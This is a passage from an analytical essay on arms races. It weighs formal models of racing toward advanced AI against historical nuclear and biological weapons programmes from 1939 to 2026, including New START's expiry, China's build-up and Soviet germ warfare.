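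So the prospect of a severe catastrophe justifies pausing only if the rival would pause too or the state has a large enough lead to win anyway. Roussel and colleagues found conditions in which the leader pauses and the laggard races to overtake it. They also found that uncertainty about whether anyone can build superintelligence makes pausing more attractive, much as low decisiveness does in the other models.

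The 15 per cent is a judgement based on surveys of AI researchers, in which between 38 and 51 per cent of respondents saw at least a 10 per cent chance of such disasters. The choice between pausing and racing is also starker than the one most governments face, since a government can continue a programme and double the number of tests. The assumption that a pause removes all the risk favours pausing.

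Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, made a similar case without a formal model. They defined AGI (artificial general intelligence) as AI at least as proficient as the most competent people in every cognitive field. They accepted for the sake of argument that AGI may come soon, that whoever controls it could dominate everyone else, and that national security depends on who does. They argued that racing could still be a mistake because it adds to several dangers, including loss of control, misuse and preventive war. They also doubted that the first state to build AGI would dominate the others.

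Their conclusion depends on racing making AI substantially more dangerous. They cite Armstrong and colleagues and Emery-Xu and colleagues, among others, to support this, but the trade-off between safety and speed is an assumption of those models, so the models cannot be evidence that it exists. People who favour racing reply that researchers need advanced systems to learn how to make them safe, and that such systems may do some of the safety research. If so, going faster would reduce safety less than it does in the models.

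Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also concede that racing may be justified if the rival is certain to race. They think such certainty is implausible, partly because a state can influence its rival through deterrence or offers of cooperation. Rendall and colleagues wrote in 2026 that China did not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence, so an American sprint might provoke China to race. This argument is weaker if China is racing in secret or soon will be.

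These models apply less well to ordinary military AI, which shifts power much less than the weapons they describe. Its failures are also more likely to kill civilians or the user's own troops than to ruin both rivals, so a government has less reason to fear a rival's haste. Contagious biological weapons fit the models better, since an outbreak could reach every country no matter who caused it.

### Commanders who want weapons that work

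Richard Danzig argued in *Technology Roulette* that fear of what an enemy might be doing makes a military more willing to take risks. This can happen even if the enemy is doing nothing. Officials who cannot see into the enemy's laboratories may assume that it has already accepted the dangers they are still studying, and that they will fall behind if they wait. Their position resembles that of a state in the models that believes it is behind.

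In the same report for CNAS, Danzig doubted that anyone could reliably estimate the risk of losing control of complex new systems. Officials are then likely to pay more attention to an enemy they can describe than to an accident whose risk they cannot quantify. He also thought that keeping people in the loop, so that a machine does not act alone, brings little benefit, and less over time. If he was right, officials cannot count on human operators to correct the faults of a rushed system.

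Michael Horowitz and others reply that commanders want weapons that work. An officer whose drones attack the wrong vehicles may lose the battle and perhaps his own soldiers, so unreliability is a reason to wait. Fear of war could even strengthen this motive, since the weapon is more likely to be used in combat soon. A commenter in *ai arms race*, a LessWrong discussion of Armstrong and colleagues' paper, made the related point that developers may need some safety for their systems to be effective at all.

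Horowitz said in ChinaTalk's *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth* that about 40 militaries had deployed autonomous weapon systems since the early 1980s. This figure does not show how reliable the systems were when they entered service, or how many other systems commanders rejected.

Commanders also tolerate a good deal of failure if a weapon is useful enough. Stafford and colleagues, citing Danzig, note that aviation accidents killed more than 15,000 people in the United States during the Second World War, as the US military rapidly adopted new kinds of aircraft. The country was at war, and a country that only feared war might have accepted fewer deaths. But the aircraft worked well enough to be worth flying, which was the standard they had to meet. Political leaders can also press the armed forces to tolerate more risk, and the Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026 heavily emphasized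 speed.

A weapon can also satisfy the commander but endanger other people. The US government developed cyberweapons that criminals later stole and used. The weapons worked, so a commander who cared only about reliability would have had no reason to hold them back.

The disagreement between Danzig and Horowitz depends first on how much safety slows progress. Armstrong and colleagues assume that each unit of safety takes away one unit of progress. If it takes away k units instead, the most safety a leader can adopt and still win is Δ/(ke), where Δ is its lead and e is the enmity between the teams. With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.5, reducing k from 1 to 0.5 lowers the chance of disaster from 60 to 20 per cent. If k is 0.4 or less, the leader can take every precaution and still win. If k is 0.2 or less, it can do so even at an enmity of 1, so fear no longer affects safety.

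*Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) argues that rules often slow AI development only a little, and that well-designed ones can speed it up by reducing uncertainty. Abiri cites companies that say governance has streamlined their work. But much of the research he draws on concerns environmental regulation, so it is a poor guide to how long it takes to test whether an enemy can deceive a targeting system.

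Abiri also argues that no lead in AI lasts long, since the performance gap between American and Chinese systems fell from nine to two per cent in thirteen months. In the race models, a smaller lead (Δ) makes the leader less careful. But if the loser can catch up within months, losing also does less harm, so enmity (e) should be lower. If Δ and e fall in proportion, the leader's safety does not change. The danger is greatest if officials see that the lead is small but still believe the first to finish will win for good.

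The disagreement also depends on whether failures appear before deployment. Suppose that skipping tests saves 12 months but leaves a 70 per cent chance of a serious fault, which takes 18 months to repair. If trials always reveal the fault, repairs take 12.6 months on average. Horowitz's reply then works well, because even a frightened government saves no time by rushing. If trials reveal only one fault in five, repairs take about 2.5 months on average. The government then gets the weapon about nine and a half months sooner, but with a 56 per cent chance of a serious undetected fault.

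Faults are easier to detect in some weapons than in others. The failure of the American satellite launch in December 1957 was obvious within seconds, and engineers could start work on the fault. An AI system that assesses whether an enemy is about to attack may perform well for years and then fail in its first serious crisis, when the enemy behaves in a way nobody has seen before. Real attacks are rare, so its designers have few examples to test it on. Edward Geist and Andrew Lohn, whom Stafford and colleagues quote, expect the riskiest period to come immediately after AI makes a new capability possible. During that period, a commander may have no evidence that the system is unreliable, and so no reason of his own to wait.

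## Nuclear weapons programmes under fear of war, 1939 to 2026

Emery-Xu and colleagues presumed that the United States took more risks to build the atomic bomb because its competitor was Germany. Historians can check such presumptions because most American and British records from the period are now open.

### The atomic bomb

Two chemists in Berlin split the uranium atom in December 1938. On 2 August 1939, a month before war began in Europe, Albert Einstein signed a letter to President Roosevelt that the physicist Leo Szilard had drafted. They wrote that uranium might be used to make extremely powerful bombs, and that Germany had stopped selling ore from the Czechoslovak mines it had seized. Roosevelt appointed a committee, which gave the physicists $6,000 for experiments. The sum was small, but even Einstein and Szilard thought such a bomb might be too heavy for an aircraft to carry.

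In March 1940 Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, refugee physicists working in Birmingham, calculated that a few kilograms of a rare form of uranium would be enough for a bomb. They argued that no shelter would protect people from such a bomb, so Britain should build one to deter Germany even if it never meant to strike first. A British government committee, code-named MAUD, reported in July 1941 that a bomb was feasible and could be ready by the end of 1943. The committee thought the work worthwhile even if the war ended before the bomb was ready, because no country would want to be caught without such a weapon. In October 1941, two months before the United States entered the war, Roosevelt ordered his science advisers to speed up the research.

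Roosevelt's order is a good example of a country at peace pursuing a weapon because it feared a war. But the fear of a German bomb was already two years old by then, and the British calculation was new. The large effort therefore seems to have begun when it did because of the technical opportunity, though fear helped to make it as large as it was.

The project took risks once the United States was at war. The army built factories for several methods of making bomb material before anyone knew which would work. In December 1942 Enrico Fermi's team started the first nuclear reactor under the stands of a University of Chicago sports ground, because a labour dispute had delayed the building meant for it outside the city. Arthur Compton, who was in charge, did not ask the university's president for permission because he expected a refusal.

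Germany was much further from a bomb than the Allies feared. In early 1942 the German army concluded that a bomb would come too late to affect the war, and it handed most of the research back to civilian institutes. The Allies learned that Germany was not close to a bomb in November 1944, when the physicist Samuel Goudsmit, on an intelligence mission in Strasbourg, read captured papers. Joseph Rotblat left the Los Alamos laboratory the next month because the German threat had been his reason for working there. No other scientist left on those grounds. Robert Oppenheimer, the laboratory's director, later testified that his staff never worked harder to speed up the work than after Germany surrendered in May 1945.

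Fear of a German bomb explains the start of the project much better than its completion. If that fear had still been driving the project, support should have fallen after November 1944. But by then the government had built the factories and was on its way to spending about $2 billion. It was also still fighting Japan, and some officials expected the bomb to strengthen their position against the Soviet Union.

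Germany also gives a rough idea of what happens without the fear. Its scientists began work in 1939 with a head start. They thought they were ahead, and their government was not worried about an American bomb. When German physicists held prisoner in Britain heard about Hiroshima, some at first refused to believe it. But Germany also had fewer resources and had driven out many of its best physicists, so its lack of fear cannot account for the whole difference.

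Later programmes suggest how long a bomb takes in peacetime. Britain, whose scientists had worked at Los Alamos, took nearly six years, from January 1947 to October 1952. France tested its first bomb in 1960. Both countries already knew that a bomb would work. Without the war, the first atomic bomb would probably have come in the 1950s or later instead of 1945, but much of that difference is due to the war itself rather than the fear that preceded it.

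### The hydrogen bomb

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb on 29 August 1949. The CIA had thought the most likely date was mid-1953, so American officials had good reason to distrust reassuring estimates. Some of them proposed an urgent programme to build a hydrogen bomb, which uses an atomic bomb to set off nuclear fusion and can be hundreds of times more powerful.

In October 1949 the General Advisory Committee, a group of scientists who advised the US Atomic Energy Commission, unanimously opposed an all-out programme to develop the hydrogen bomb. Six members wanted the United States to promise never to build the weapon. Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi wanted to invite other countries to make the same promise. The committee also recommended making more bomb material and developing atomic weapons for the battlefield, so it was not calling for restraint in general.

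On 31 January 1950 President Truman discussed with three advisers, for about seven minutes, whether to develop a hydrogen bomb. He asked whether the Russians could build one, heard that they could, and said that the United States had no choice. He also faced political pressure at home to go ahead. Influential members of Congress wanted the weapon, and his critics already blamed him for the communist victory in China.

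Truman was right that the Soviet Union would build a hydrogen bomb. Andrei Sakharov had proposed a design in 1948, and a bomb based on it exploded in August 1953. A more powerful type followed in November 1955. Sakharov later wrote that Stalin would have seen American restraint as a trick or a sign of weakness, so an American promise would probably not have stopped him.

It is less clear whether the United States could have safely waited. Herbert York, a physicist who had run one of the American weapons laboratories, argued in *The Advisors* (1976) that it could have. He thought that if the Americans had started only after the Soviet test of 1953, they would have had a full-scale hydrogen bomb at about the same time as the Soviet Union, and their many atomic bombs would have deterred an attack until then. The United States tested its first full-scale hydrogen device in November 1952. If York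 was right, fear brought the American weapon forward by about three years without making the country much safer.

When Truman ordered work on the hydrogen bomb, the design his advisers had in mind did not work. Stanislaw Ulam and Edward Teller did not find a better one until early 1951. Extra money and staff helped them test the idea quickly, but nobody can say whether they would have thought of it later if there had been less fear of war.

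The programme also had a serious accident. On 1 March 1954 a bomb in the Marshall Islands exploded with a force of 15 megatons, about two and a half times the predicted force, because its designers had overlooked a reaction in the lithium fuel. Radioactive fallout reached inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the boat's crew died. A slower programme might have made the same mistake, so the accident is weaker evidence of haste than the reactor in Chicago.

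### The missile gap

After the Soviet Union tested an intercontinental missile in August 1957 and launched Sputnik that October, many Americans believed that the Soviets would soon have far more missiles than the United States. Intelligence estimates supported this belief at first.

| Date of US estimate | Soviet intercontinental missiles |
|---|---|
| August 1958 | 500 possible by 1961 or 1962 |
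| February 1960 | 140 to 200 by mid-1961 |
| June 1961 | 50 to 100 by mid-1961 |
| September 1961 | 10 to 25 in service |
| Actual number in 1961 | About 4 |

The analysts of 1958 were estimating how many missiles Soviet industry could produce, without knowing how many Soviet leaders had decided to produce. Khrushchev encouraged overestimates by boasting that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages. The US Air Force, which wanted more missiles of its own, gave higher figures than the army and navy. Satellites first returned photographs in August 1960, and the estimates fell once the photographs covered enough of the Soviet Union.

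Fear of a missile gap cannot have started the main American missile programmes, because Atlas and Polaris were under way by 1956, but it did speed some of them up. After Sputnik, the navy moved the date for its first Polaris submarine from 1963 to 1960, and met the new date. President Eisenhower rejected much larger proposals, partly because photographs from U-2 spy planes showed no sign of a Soviet rush to deploy missiles.

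John F. Kennedy had campaigned on the missile gap, and in March 1961 he asked Congress for more Polaris submarines and more capacity to build Minuteman missiles. The September estimate removed the original reason for alarm, but his administration later planned a force of 1,000 Minuteman and 656 Polaris missiles. Air Force commanders had wanted several times as many Minuteman missiles, so Kennedy's advisers saw 1,000 as a compromise. Defense Secretary Robert McNamara said in 1967 that the United States would not have needed so large an arsenal if it had known more about Soviet plans.

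Fear of a missile gap therefore brought some US deployments forward by a few years and probably added hundreds of missiles. It also left the Soviet Union behind the United States in long-range missiles, which was one of Khrushchev's reasons for secretly sending shorter-range missiles to Cuba in 1962.

### Restraint after Cuba

During the Cuban Missile Crisis, Kennedy and Khrushchev both came to fear losing control of events. On 27 October 1962, as 80,000 Hours recounts, an American U-2 pilot made a navigation error near the North Pole and strayed into Soviet airspace. Soviet fighters took off to intercept him, and nuclear-armed American fighters took off to protect him. He turned back in time. Khrushchev asked Kennedy whether the flight was a provocation, but their letters took many hours to arrive.

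In June 1963 the two governments agreed to set up a direct teleprinter link, the hotline. In August they and Britain signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty, which forbids nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. The crisis was only one of the reasons for the treaty. Negotiators had been discussing a test ban since 1958, and the fallout from the 1954 accident had turned many people against testing. But the talks had stalled over inspections, and after the crisis both leaders were more willing to accept a partial ban that did not require inspections.

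The treaty did little to slow nuclear weapons development, because it allowed underground tests. The United States carried out most of its nuclear tests after signing it. Soviet leaders also concluded from the crisis that they had been too weak, and by about 1970 they had more intercontinental missiles than the United States.

After the Cuban missile crisis, the superpowers feared both an accidental war and a stronger rival. In the race models, these fears have opposite effects on restraint. The two governments restrained themselves mainly in ways that didn't require either of them to give up a weapon.

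### Pakistan after 1971

India defeated Pakistan in a two-week war in December 1971, and East Pakistan became Bangladesh. Zulfikar Ali Bhutto, who then took power in what remained of the country, gathered his scientists in January 1972 and asked them for a nuclear bomb. His fear of India was realistic, because India had just shown that its conventional forces were much stronger, and Pakistan's allies had not prevented the defeat.

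India tested a nuclear device in May 1974 and called the test peaceful. The test made Pakistan want the bomb more, and it also affected how Pakistan got one. That September Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist working in the Netherlands, wrote to Bhutto to offer his help. Khan knew the designs of European centrifuges for enriching uranium, and the programme he later led produced the material for Pakistan's first weapons.

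But Bhutto had wanted the bomb before either event. In 1965, as foreign minister, he said that Pakistanis would eat grass if necessary to match an Indian bomb, but President Ayub Khan turned down the idea of building one. The defeat of 1971 discredited the army and put Bhutto, the bomb's best-known supporter, in charge. Without that war, Pakistan would probably have started its programme later, perhaps after the Indian test.

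Despite this fear, Pakistan's programme moved slowly. The Indian test also led exporting countries to tighten their rules, and France withdrew from a deal to supply a plant for extracting plutonium. Pakistan probably could not have assembled a bomb until the mid-1980s, and it first tested in May 1998, about two weeks after new Indian tests. *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026), a chapter of the yearbook of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), reports that during a clash in May 2025 India used conventional weapons to strike Pakistani air and missile bases that probably have nuclear roles. Both countries then took deliberate steps to keep the fighting conventional.

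### Three explanations for building the bomb

In *Why Do States Build Nuclear Weapons?* (1996), the political scientist Scott Sagan compared three explanations. The first is security, in which a state builds the bomb because a rival, especially a nuclear-armed one, threatens it. The second is domestic politics, in which scientists, officers or politicians promote the bomb because it serves their own interests. The third is norms, meaning shared ideas about what a modern or responsible state should do.

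Sagan warned that supporters of the security explanation often start with a decision to build the bomb and look back for a threat that could have caused it. Most states have some enemy, so a historian who does this will usually find a threat. A better test is whether the timing of the threat fits the decision, and whether other states with the same enemy made the same choice.

The threat from China made an Indian nuclear programme easier to justify, but it does not explain why India waited until 1974 to test a device. China beat India in a war in 1962 and tested a bomb in 1964, so a government moved mainly by fear should have hurried. Indian leaders instead argued about the bomb for years. Sagan pointed out that Indira Gandhi decided on the test with a small circle of scientists and personal advisers. She was unpopular at the time, and her support rose afterwards.

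The security explanation does not easily account for why France built a bomb and West Germany did not. French leaders doubted that the United States would risk its own cities to defend Paris, but West Germany had as much reason for doubt and was much closer to the same enemy. French leaders also associated nuclear weapons with national greatness, which fits the norms explanation. The comparison is imperfect because West Germany had promised its allies in 1954 not to make nuclear weapons on its territory, and it depended on their goodwill.

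Some states have given up nuclear weapons. Ukraine inherited about 1,900 strategic warheads from the Soviet Union and, despite having reason to fear Russia, had sent them all there by 1996. It received security assurances and aid, and Sagan thought it also wanted to avoid a reputation for defying the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Keeping the weapons would have been difficult anyway, because Moscow controlled the launch codes. South Africa dismantled six bombs after Cuban troops began to leave Angola and the Cold War ended, apparently because it had less to fear. But its white government was also preparing to share power and may not have wanted its successors to inherit the bombs.

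The American cases combine the first two explanations. The Air Force and its supporters in Congress gained from claims of a missile gap, but they could not have used those claims if the public had not been afraid. Fear was present in nearly all these programmes, but it was also present in countries that built no nuclear weapons, and we would need cross-country statistics to know how often that happened.

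### New START and the arsenals

Since 2022, tension has most clearly affected the agreements that limited nuclear weapons. New START, which the United States and Russia signed in 2010, allowed each country 1,550 deployed strategic warheads and 700 deployed missiles and bombers. Russia suspended its participation in February 2023, claiming that Western support for Ukraine made inspections impossible (Breaking Defense, 2026). President Putin and the Biden administration both promised to stay within the limits, so the war in Ukraine ended verification first and the limits only later.

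Without inspections, each side was less certain that the other was complying. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* quotes an American compliance report, which found that Russia may have slightly exceeded the warhead limit for parts of 2024. In September 2025 Russia offered to keep to the limits for a year after the treaty ended, without verification. President Trump said this sounded like a good idea. But the treaty expired on 5 February 2026 without an American reply to the offer (Liang, 2026, *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty*). Trump instead called for a better treaty that would include China. A week later, Russia said it would respect the old limits as long as Washington did (Wolf, 2026).

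According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Nukes Without Limits*, both countries seem ready to deploy more weapons. SIPRI's latest estimates are for January 2026, the month before the treaty expired, so they can't be used to confirm this.

| Country | Warheads available for use, January 2026 | Change during 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Russia | About 4,400 | Higher, partly because of a reassessment |
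| United States | About 3,700 | Stable |
| China | About 620 | Up by about 20 |
| France | About 290 | Stable |
| United Kingdom | About 225 | Stable |
| India | About 190 | Slightly higher |
| Pakistan | About 170 | Stable |
| Israel | About 90 | Stable |
| North Korea | About 60 | Up by about 10 |

The total of about 9,745 is roughly 130 more than SIPRI's estimate for a year earlier. Russia accounts for about two-thirds of the increase, and some of that reflects new information about warheads that already existed. The world total including retired warheads, 12,187, is still falling, but only because Russia and the United States are dismantling old ones. Future counts will be less reliable because the two countries no longer exchange the data that New START required.

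Governments can raise budgets out of fear without getting weapons any sooner. The largest nuclear programmes are late despite high tension. Kristensen and Korda report that the new American land-based missile, Sentinel, is at least four years late and about 81 per cent over its original cost. Russia's Sarmat missile is more than eight years late, and most of its test launches have failed. Russia's problems come partly from sanctions and from the need to produce conventional weapons for the war in Ukraine, so the war has probably slowed its nuclear modernisation.

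Fear is also only one of the reasons Kristensen and Korda give for modernisation. Old weapons wear out, companies lobby for contracts, media hype influences policy, and few treaties now limit the arsenals. They think the most important reason may be that every nuclear-armed state wants to be sure it could retaliate after an attack, even as its rivals improve their weapons and defences. A force that can survive an attack may also look like preparation to launch one, which is the security dilemma Jervis described.

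### China's build-up

China's programme is the most likely case of recent acceleration. In 2020 the Pentagon put China's stockpile in the low 200s and expected it to at least double within ten years. Its later estimates show the stockpile passing 600 in about four years. Unlike the analysts of the missile gap, who had forecast far too many Soviet missiles, the Pentagon at first underestimated China's growth.

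As part of its build-up, China has dug three large fields of missile silos, which are visible from space. The Pentagon believes that China has loaded more than 100 of the silos. SIPRI estimates that China now has more launchers for land-based intercontinental missiles than either Russia or the United States, though many may be empty. Kristensen and Korda think that China is trying to make its forces more likely to survive a first strike, which would suggest that it fears an American attack. But China has said little about its reasons, and it could also have built the silos because it wants the status of a superpower.

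The number of silos also overstates the number of weapons. China keeps most of its warheads in storage and does not seem to have put multiple warheads on the missiles in the new fields, although it could. The European Council on Foreign Relations' *From declaration to feasibility* cites the arms control specialist Jeffrey Lewis, who thinks China would probably stay below New START's limit of 700 deployed missiles and bombers even if it filled every launcher.

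China's build-up has in turn become Washington's main argument against a treaty with Russia alone. On 19 November 2026 Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen and agreed to hold a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. The Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) noted that they announced no steps towards limiting their arsenals. In his own statement, however, Xi did not repeat China's usual demand that the other two make deep cuts first. The association's editorial *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026) stressed that there were still no negotiations and that the five oldest nuclear powers had held a similar dialogue since 2010 without tangible results.

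### Nuclear testing

In October 2025 Trump said that the United States would resume nuclear testing to keep up with Russia and China, which he accused of testing secretly. Both countries deny it. His energy secretary soon said the planned tests would not include nuclear explosions. The United States has not carried out a nuclear explosion since 1992. Kommersant's *Глава ПК ОДВЗЯИ предупредил об «эффекте домино» в случае новых ядерных испытаний* reported in November 2026 that no officially recognised nuclear power had tested since the mid-1990s. North Korea carried out the most recent test in 2017.

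Russia has taken a step towards resuming nuclear tests but has not carried one out. It withdrew its ratification of the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in November 2023 but promised not to test unless the United States did, according to Digi24's *Avertismentul Moscovei privind testele nucleare*. Robert Floyd, who heads the organisation that monitors for nuclear tests, told Kommersant that a test by one major power could lead other countries to test in turn.

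Another reason for restraint, according to some American specialists whose views Losey (2025) reported in *Experts*, is that other countries would follow an American test with their own and use the opportunity to catch up. China would have more to learn from new tests, since it has carried out 45 and the United States more than 1,000. In this case, a government that fears its rival can do better by leaving the test ban in place.

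The suspicion about China has so far led to more work on detecting nuclear tests than on conducting them. A country can muffle a small nuclear explosion by setting it off in a large underground cavity, a technique called decoupling. *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally* (Trevithick, 2026) describes an American government experiment that uses ordinary explosives to learn how to recognise such a blast. *US and China discussing reciprocal nuclear site visits* (Atwood and Winkie, 2026) reports that American and Chinese officials have quietly discussed the allegations during other meetings, and that in October 2026 the Trump administration was pressing for visits to each other's nuclear sites. If China agrees, these visits could help settle the dispute, as satellites did with the missile gap.

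### Iran after the strikes

Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025 and attacked Iran again in a war that began on 28 February 2026. The 2025 strikes destroyed or badly damaged all but one of Iran's known enrichment plants, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). The exception is a plant at Isfahan that Iran declared in 2025 but has never let International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspectors visit.

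The attacks therefore reduced Iran's ability to build a bomb and gave it a stronger reason to want one. They also ended most of the inspections that would show which effect is larger. The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked* reported that the IAEA inspected Iranian sites almost daily before June 2025. By November 2026 the agency could not say where 440.9 kilograms of highly enriched uranium were. If enriched further, this material would be enough for about ten bombs by the agency's usual measure.

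Iran's leaders told the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in November 2026 that talks on monitoring could not go ahead while Iran was under threat of attack, but said that they remained committed to resuming inspections later, according to the Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring can't proceed* (2026). Iran and the IAEA had agreed on inspection procedures in Cairo in September 2025, but Iran cancelled the agreement in November 2025, according to the chronology in Tabnak's *متن گزارش «رافائل گروسی» به شورای حکام و شورای امنیت* (2026).

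None of this proves that Iran is building a bomb, and Iran denies wanting one. In October 2026 Rafael Grossi, the head of the IAEA, said there was no sign that Iran had tried to repair the damaged sites, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *غروسي يستبعد تأكيد سلمية «النووي الإيراني» في غياب المفتشين*. Work at secret sites might still go undetected.

After Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, Saddam Hussein started a much larger secret programme. The historian Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer, who studied Iraqi sources, concluded in 2011 that the attack had created Iraq's determination to build the bomb. Iraq still had no bomb ten years later, when war and inspections ended the programme. Whether Iran follows the same course depends partly on how much equipment survived and whether its leaders expect another attack before they can finish a bomb.

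### Debates among American allies

Allies of the United States worry instead that it might not defend them. Britain and France, which already have nuclear weapons, have made definite plans. Britain announced in 2025 that it would buy 12 American F-35A aircraft able to carry nuclear bombs, and it expects to give the Royal Air Force a nuclear role again from the early 2030s. France plans two more squadrons of nuclear-capable aircraft by 2035, which Kristensen and Korda expect to increase its stockpile. Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine cannot explain every increase, because Britain raised the upper limit on its stockpile from 225 to 260 warheads in 2021, the year before the invasion.

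US allies without nuclear weapons have so far mostly talked about acquiring them. Prime Minister Donald Tusk told the Polish parliament in March 2025 that Poland should seek the most modern capabilities, including some related to nuclear weapons, and he was interested in France's offer to discuss protecting its neighbours. Opinion polls have repeatedly found that about 70 per cent of South Koreans want their country to have its own bomb. President Yoon Suk Yeol said in January 2023 that South Korea might build one if the threat from North Korea grew worse. Three months later, he and President Biden agreed that the United States would consult South Korea more closely on nuclear planning, and Yoon reaffirmed his country's promise not to build nuclear weapons. There is no public evidence that either country has since started a nuclear weapons programme.

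## Biological weapons programmes under fear of war, 1939 to 2026

Satellites eventually revealed how few long-range missiles the Soviet Union had in 1961. They are much less useful for detecting biological weapons programmes, because a programme can fit inside an ordinary laboratory and involve much the same work as making vaccines. Governments have mostly had to guess what their enemies were doing, and they have often guessed wrong.

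### Britain and the United States in the Second World War

In 1934 the British journalist Henry Wickham Steed published documents that he claimed showed German agents rehearsing germ attacks in the Paris and London underground railways. It is still unclear whether the documents were genuine, but they helped persuade British officials to set up a committee on germ warfare in 1936. Work on weapons began only in 1940, after war had broken out, when a small team of biologists moved into the army's chemical warfare station at Porton Down. Lord Hankey, the minister responsible, did not ask Churchill for permission to prepare for retaliation until December 1941.

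In the autumn of 1941, shortly before the United States entered the war, Secretary of War Henry Stimson asked a group of scientists whether an enemy could use germs as weapons. They reported in February 1942 that it could, and that the country should prepare to strike back as well as to defend itself. Roosevelt approved a programme that May, and it eventually employed about 4,000 people.

In March 1944 Churchill ordered half a million anthrax bombs from the United States. The factory meant to fill them had not produced any anthrax when the war ended. Britain had its own small stock of anthrax for attacking German livestock but never used it. It had also tested anthrax on Gruinard, a Scottish island that the government did not declare safe until 1990.

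Germany had no comparable programme. Hitler forbade preparations for biological attack in 1942, and German research stayed small and poorly organised. The Allies did not know this, so before the Normandy landings they made more than a million doses of a vaccine against botulinum toxin in case Germany used the toxin on the beaches.

Japan had a large biological weapons programme. Its scientists killed prisoners in experiments, and its army attacked Chinese towns with disease. British and American planners knew little about this programme, and it affected their early decisions less than their fear of a German programme that hardly existed.

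Fear of Germany therefore helped to start both Allied programmes, as it did with the atomic bomb. But before the war, the same fear had led Britain to set up a committee, not to build a weapon. The money, staff and orders for bombs came once the two countries were fighting, so these programmes are better evidence about the effects of war than about the effects of expecting it.

### Nixon's renunciation

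The American programme continued after 1945. *President Nixon's Decision to Renounce the U.S. Offensive Biological Weapons Program* (Tucker and Mahan, 2009) reports that both superpowers possessed advanced biological weapons by the late 1960s. On 25 November 1969, with nearly half a million American soldiers in Vietnam, President Nixon announced that the United States would give up its biological weapons. He did not make this conditional on the Soviet Union doing the same.

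Secretary of Defense Melvin Laird had recommended a review in April, partly because he expected criticism of the programmes. Declassified papers at the National Security Archive, a research institute in Washington, show that officials submitted their study on 10 November, about two weeks before Nixon's announcement. The decision ended a programme that, according to Issues in Science and Technology's *Biological warfare*, had just reached fruition after 25 years of effort.

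The Vietnam War was one reason for restraint. Critics at home and abroad were attacking the American use of tear gas and herbicides there, and Nixon could partly answer them by renouncing biological weapons while keeping both. The Office of the Historian's document collection *Chemical and Biological Warfare; Geneva Protocol; Biological Weapons Convention* includes a summary of a letter from Charles Yost, the ambassador to the United Nations, warning the White House that his delegation would face considerable difficulty if the policy remained unsettled.

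Nixon also had little need for the biological weapons he gave up. He publicly called them unpredictable and, according to his speechwriter William Safire, said privately that the United States would answer a germ attack with nuclear weapons. Biological weapons were also much cheaper than nuclear ones, so if they became normal, weaker countries would gain more from them than the United States.

In assurance game terms, the United States would lose very little by holding back while a rival armed, so Nixon did not have to trust the Soviet Union. His decision is evidence against the claim that a threatened state always arms. However, it was easier for him than it would have been for the leader of a country without nuclear weapons. Relations with Moscow were also improving, and talks on limiting nuclear missiles had opened in Helsinki eight days before the announcement.

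The United States destroyed its stockpile over the next few years and kept a programme of defensive research. In 1975 a Senate committee discovered that a CIA employee had kept a small amount of shellfish poison, in breach of Nixon's orders. The amount was too small to matter militarily, but Nixon had not known about it, so a foreign government could hardly have been sure that the United States had complied.

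### The Soviet expansion

The Soviet government made the opposite choice at almost the same time. *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (Leitenberg, 2014), a testimony to Congress, dates the decision to the end of 1971, when the Communist Party's Central Committee approved a massive expansion. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans the development, production and possession of such weapons, in April 1972, so most of the expansion took place after the signature. The programme eventually had 40 to 50 sites, some of them under Biopreparat, an organisation disguised as civilian.

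One explanation is that Soviet leaders thought the Americans were cheating. They had some reason to think so. From 1965 the FBI and the US Army fed Soviet intelligence false information about American research on chemical and biological weapons. After Nixon's announcement, a double agent passed messages claiming the United States was secretly continuing its programme. The CIA and the National Security Council found out only in early 1971, and the messages stopped by the middle of that year.

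Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas, who wrote the fullest history of the Soviet programme (2012), said this deception may have led to a massive expansion of Soviet work on anthrax, in a passage that appears in Bangor Daily News' *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare* (2012). They also wrote that it may have reinforced Soviet officials' existing belief that the Americans were cheating, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*. Two years later, Leitenberg told Congress that the deception had not affected the decision to violate the treaty. These claims could both be true, since a false report could enlarge one project within a programme that the leadership had other reasons to approve.

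Leitenberg based his conclusion on interviews with former officials and with scientists who had managed parts of the programme. He also noted that the Central Committee papers he had obtained never mention the deception. But those papers date from 1986 to 1992, some 15 years or more after the decision, so the omission is weak evidence. The timing also leaves room for doubt, because the messages stopped only a few months before the Central Committee acted. Soviet intelligence never found a site where the supposed American programme could have been, but this apparently persuaded no one in Moscow to stop.

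Belief in American cheating probably mattered more below the Soviet leadership. Ken Alibek, a senior Biopreparat official, later wrote that he had believed in a secret American programme until December 1991, when he visited American sites with a Soviet delegation and found no evidence of one. The story of American cheating gave people who were breaking a treaty the justification they needed, whether or not it had influenced the leadership.

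Other motives explain the programme's history better. It began in 1928. According to Leitenberg, no other country had a programme then, and neither Germany nor the United States was an enemy. However, Nuclear Secrecy Blog's *Mysteries of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program* (2012) says that France may have had one at the time. After 1971, the programme's main supporters were a few leading scientists, the army directorate in charge of it and officials of the military-industrial commission. For the scientists, military money was a way to rebuild genetics, which Stalin and Khrushchev had let the agronomist Trofim Lysenko suppress for years.

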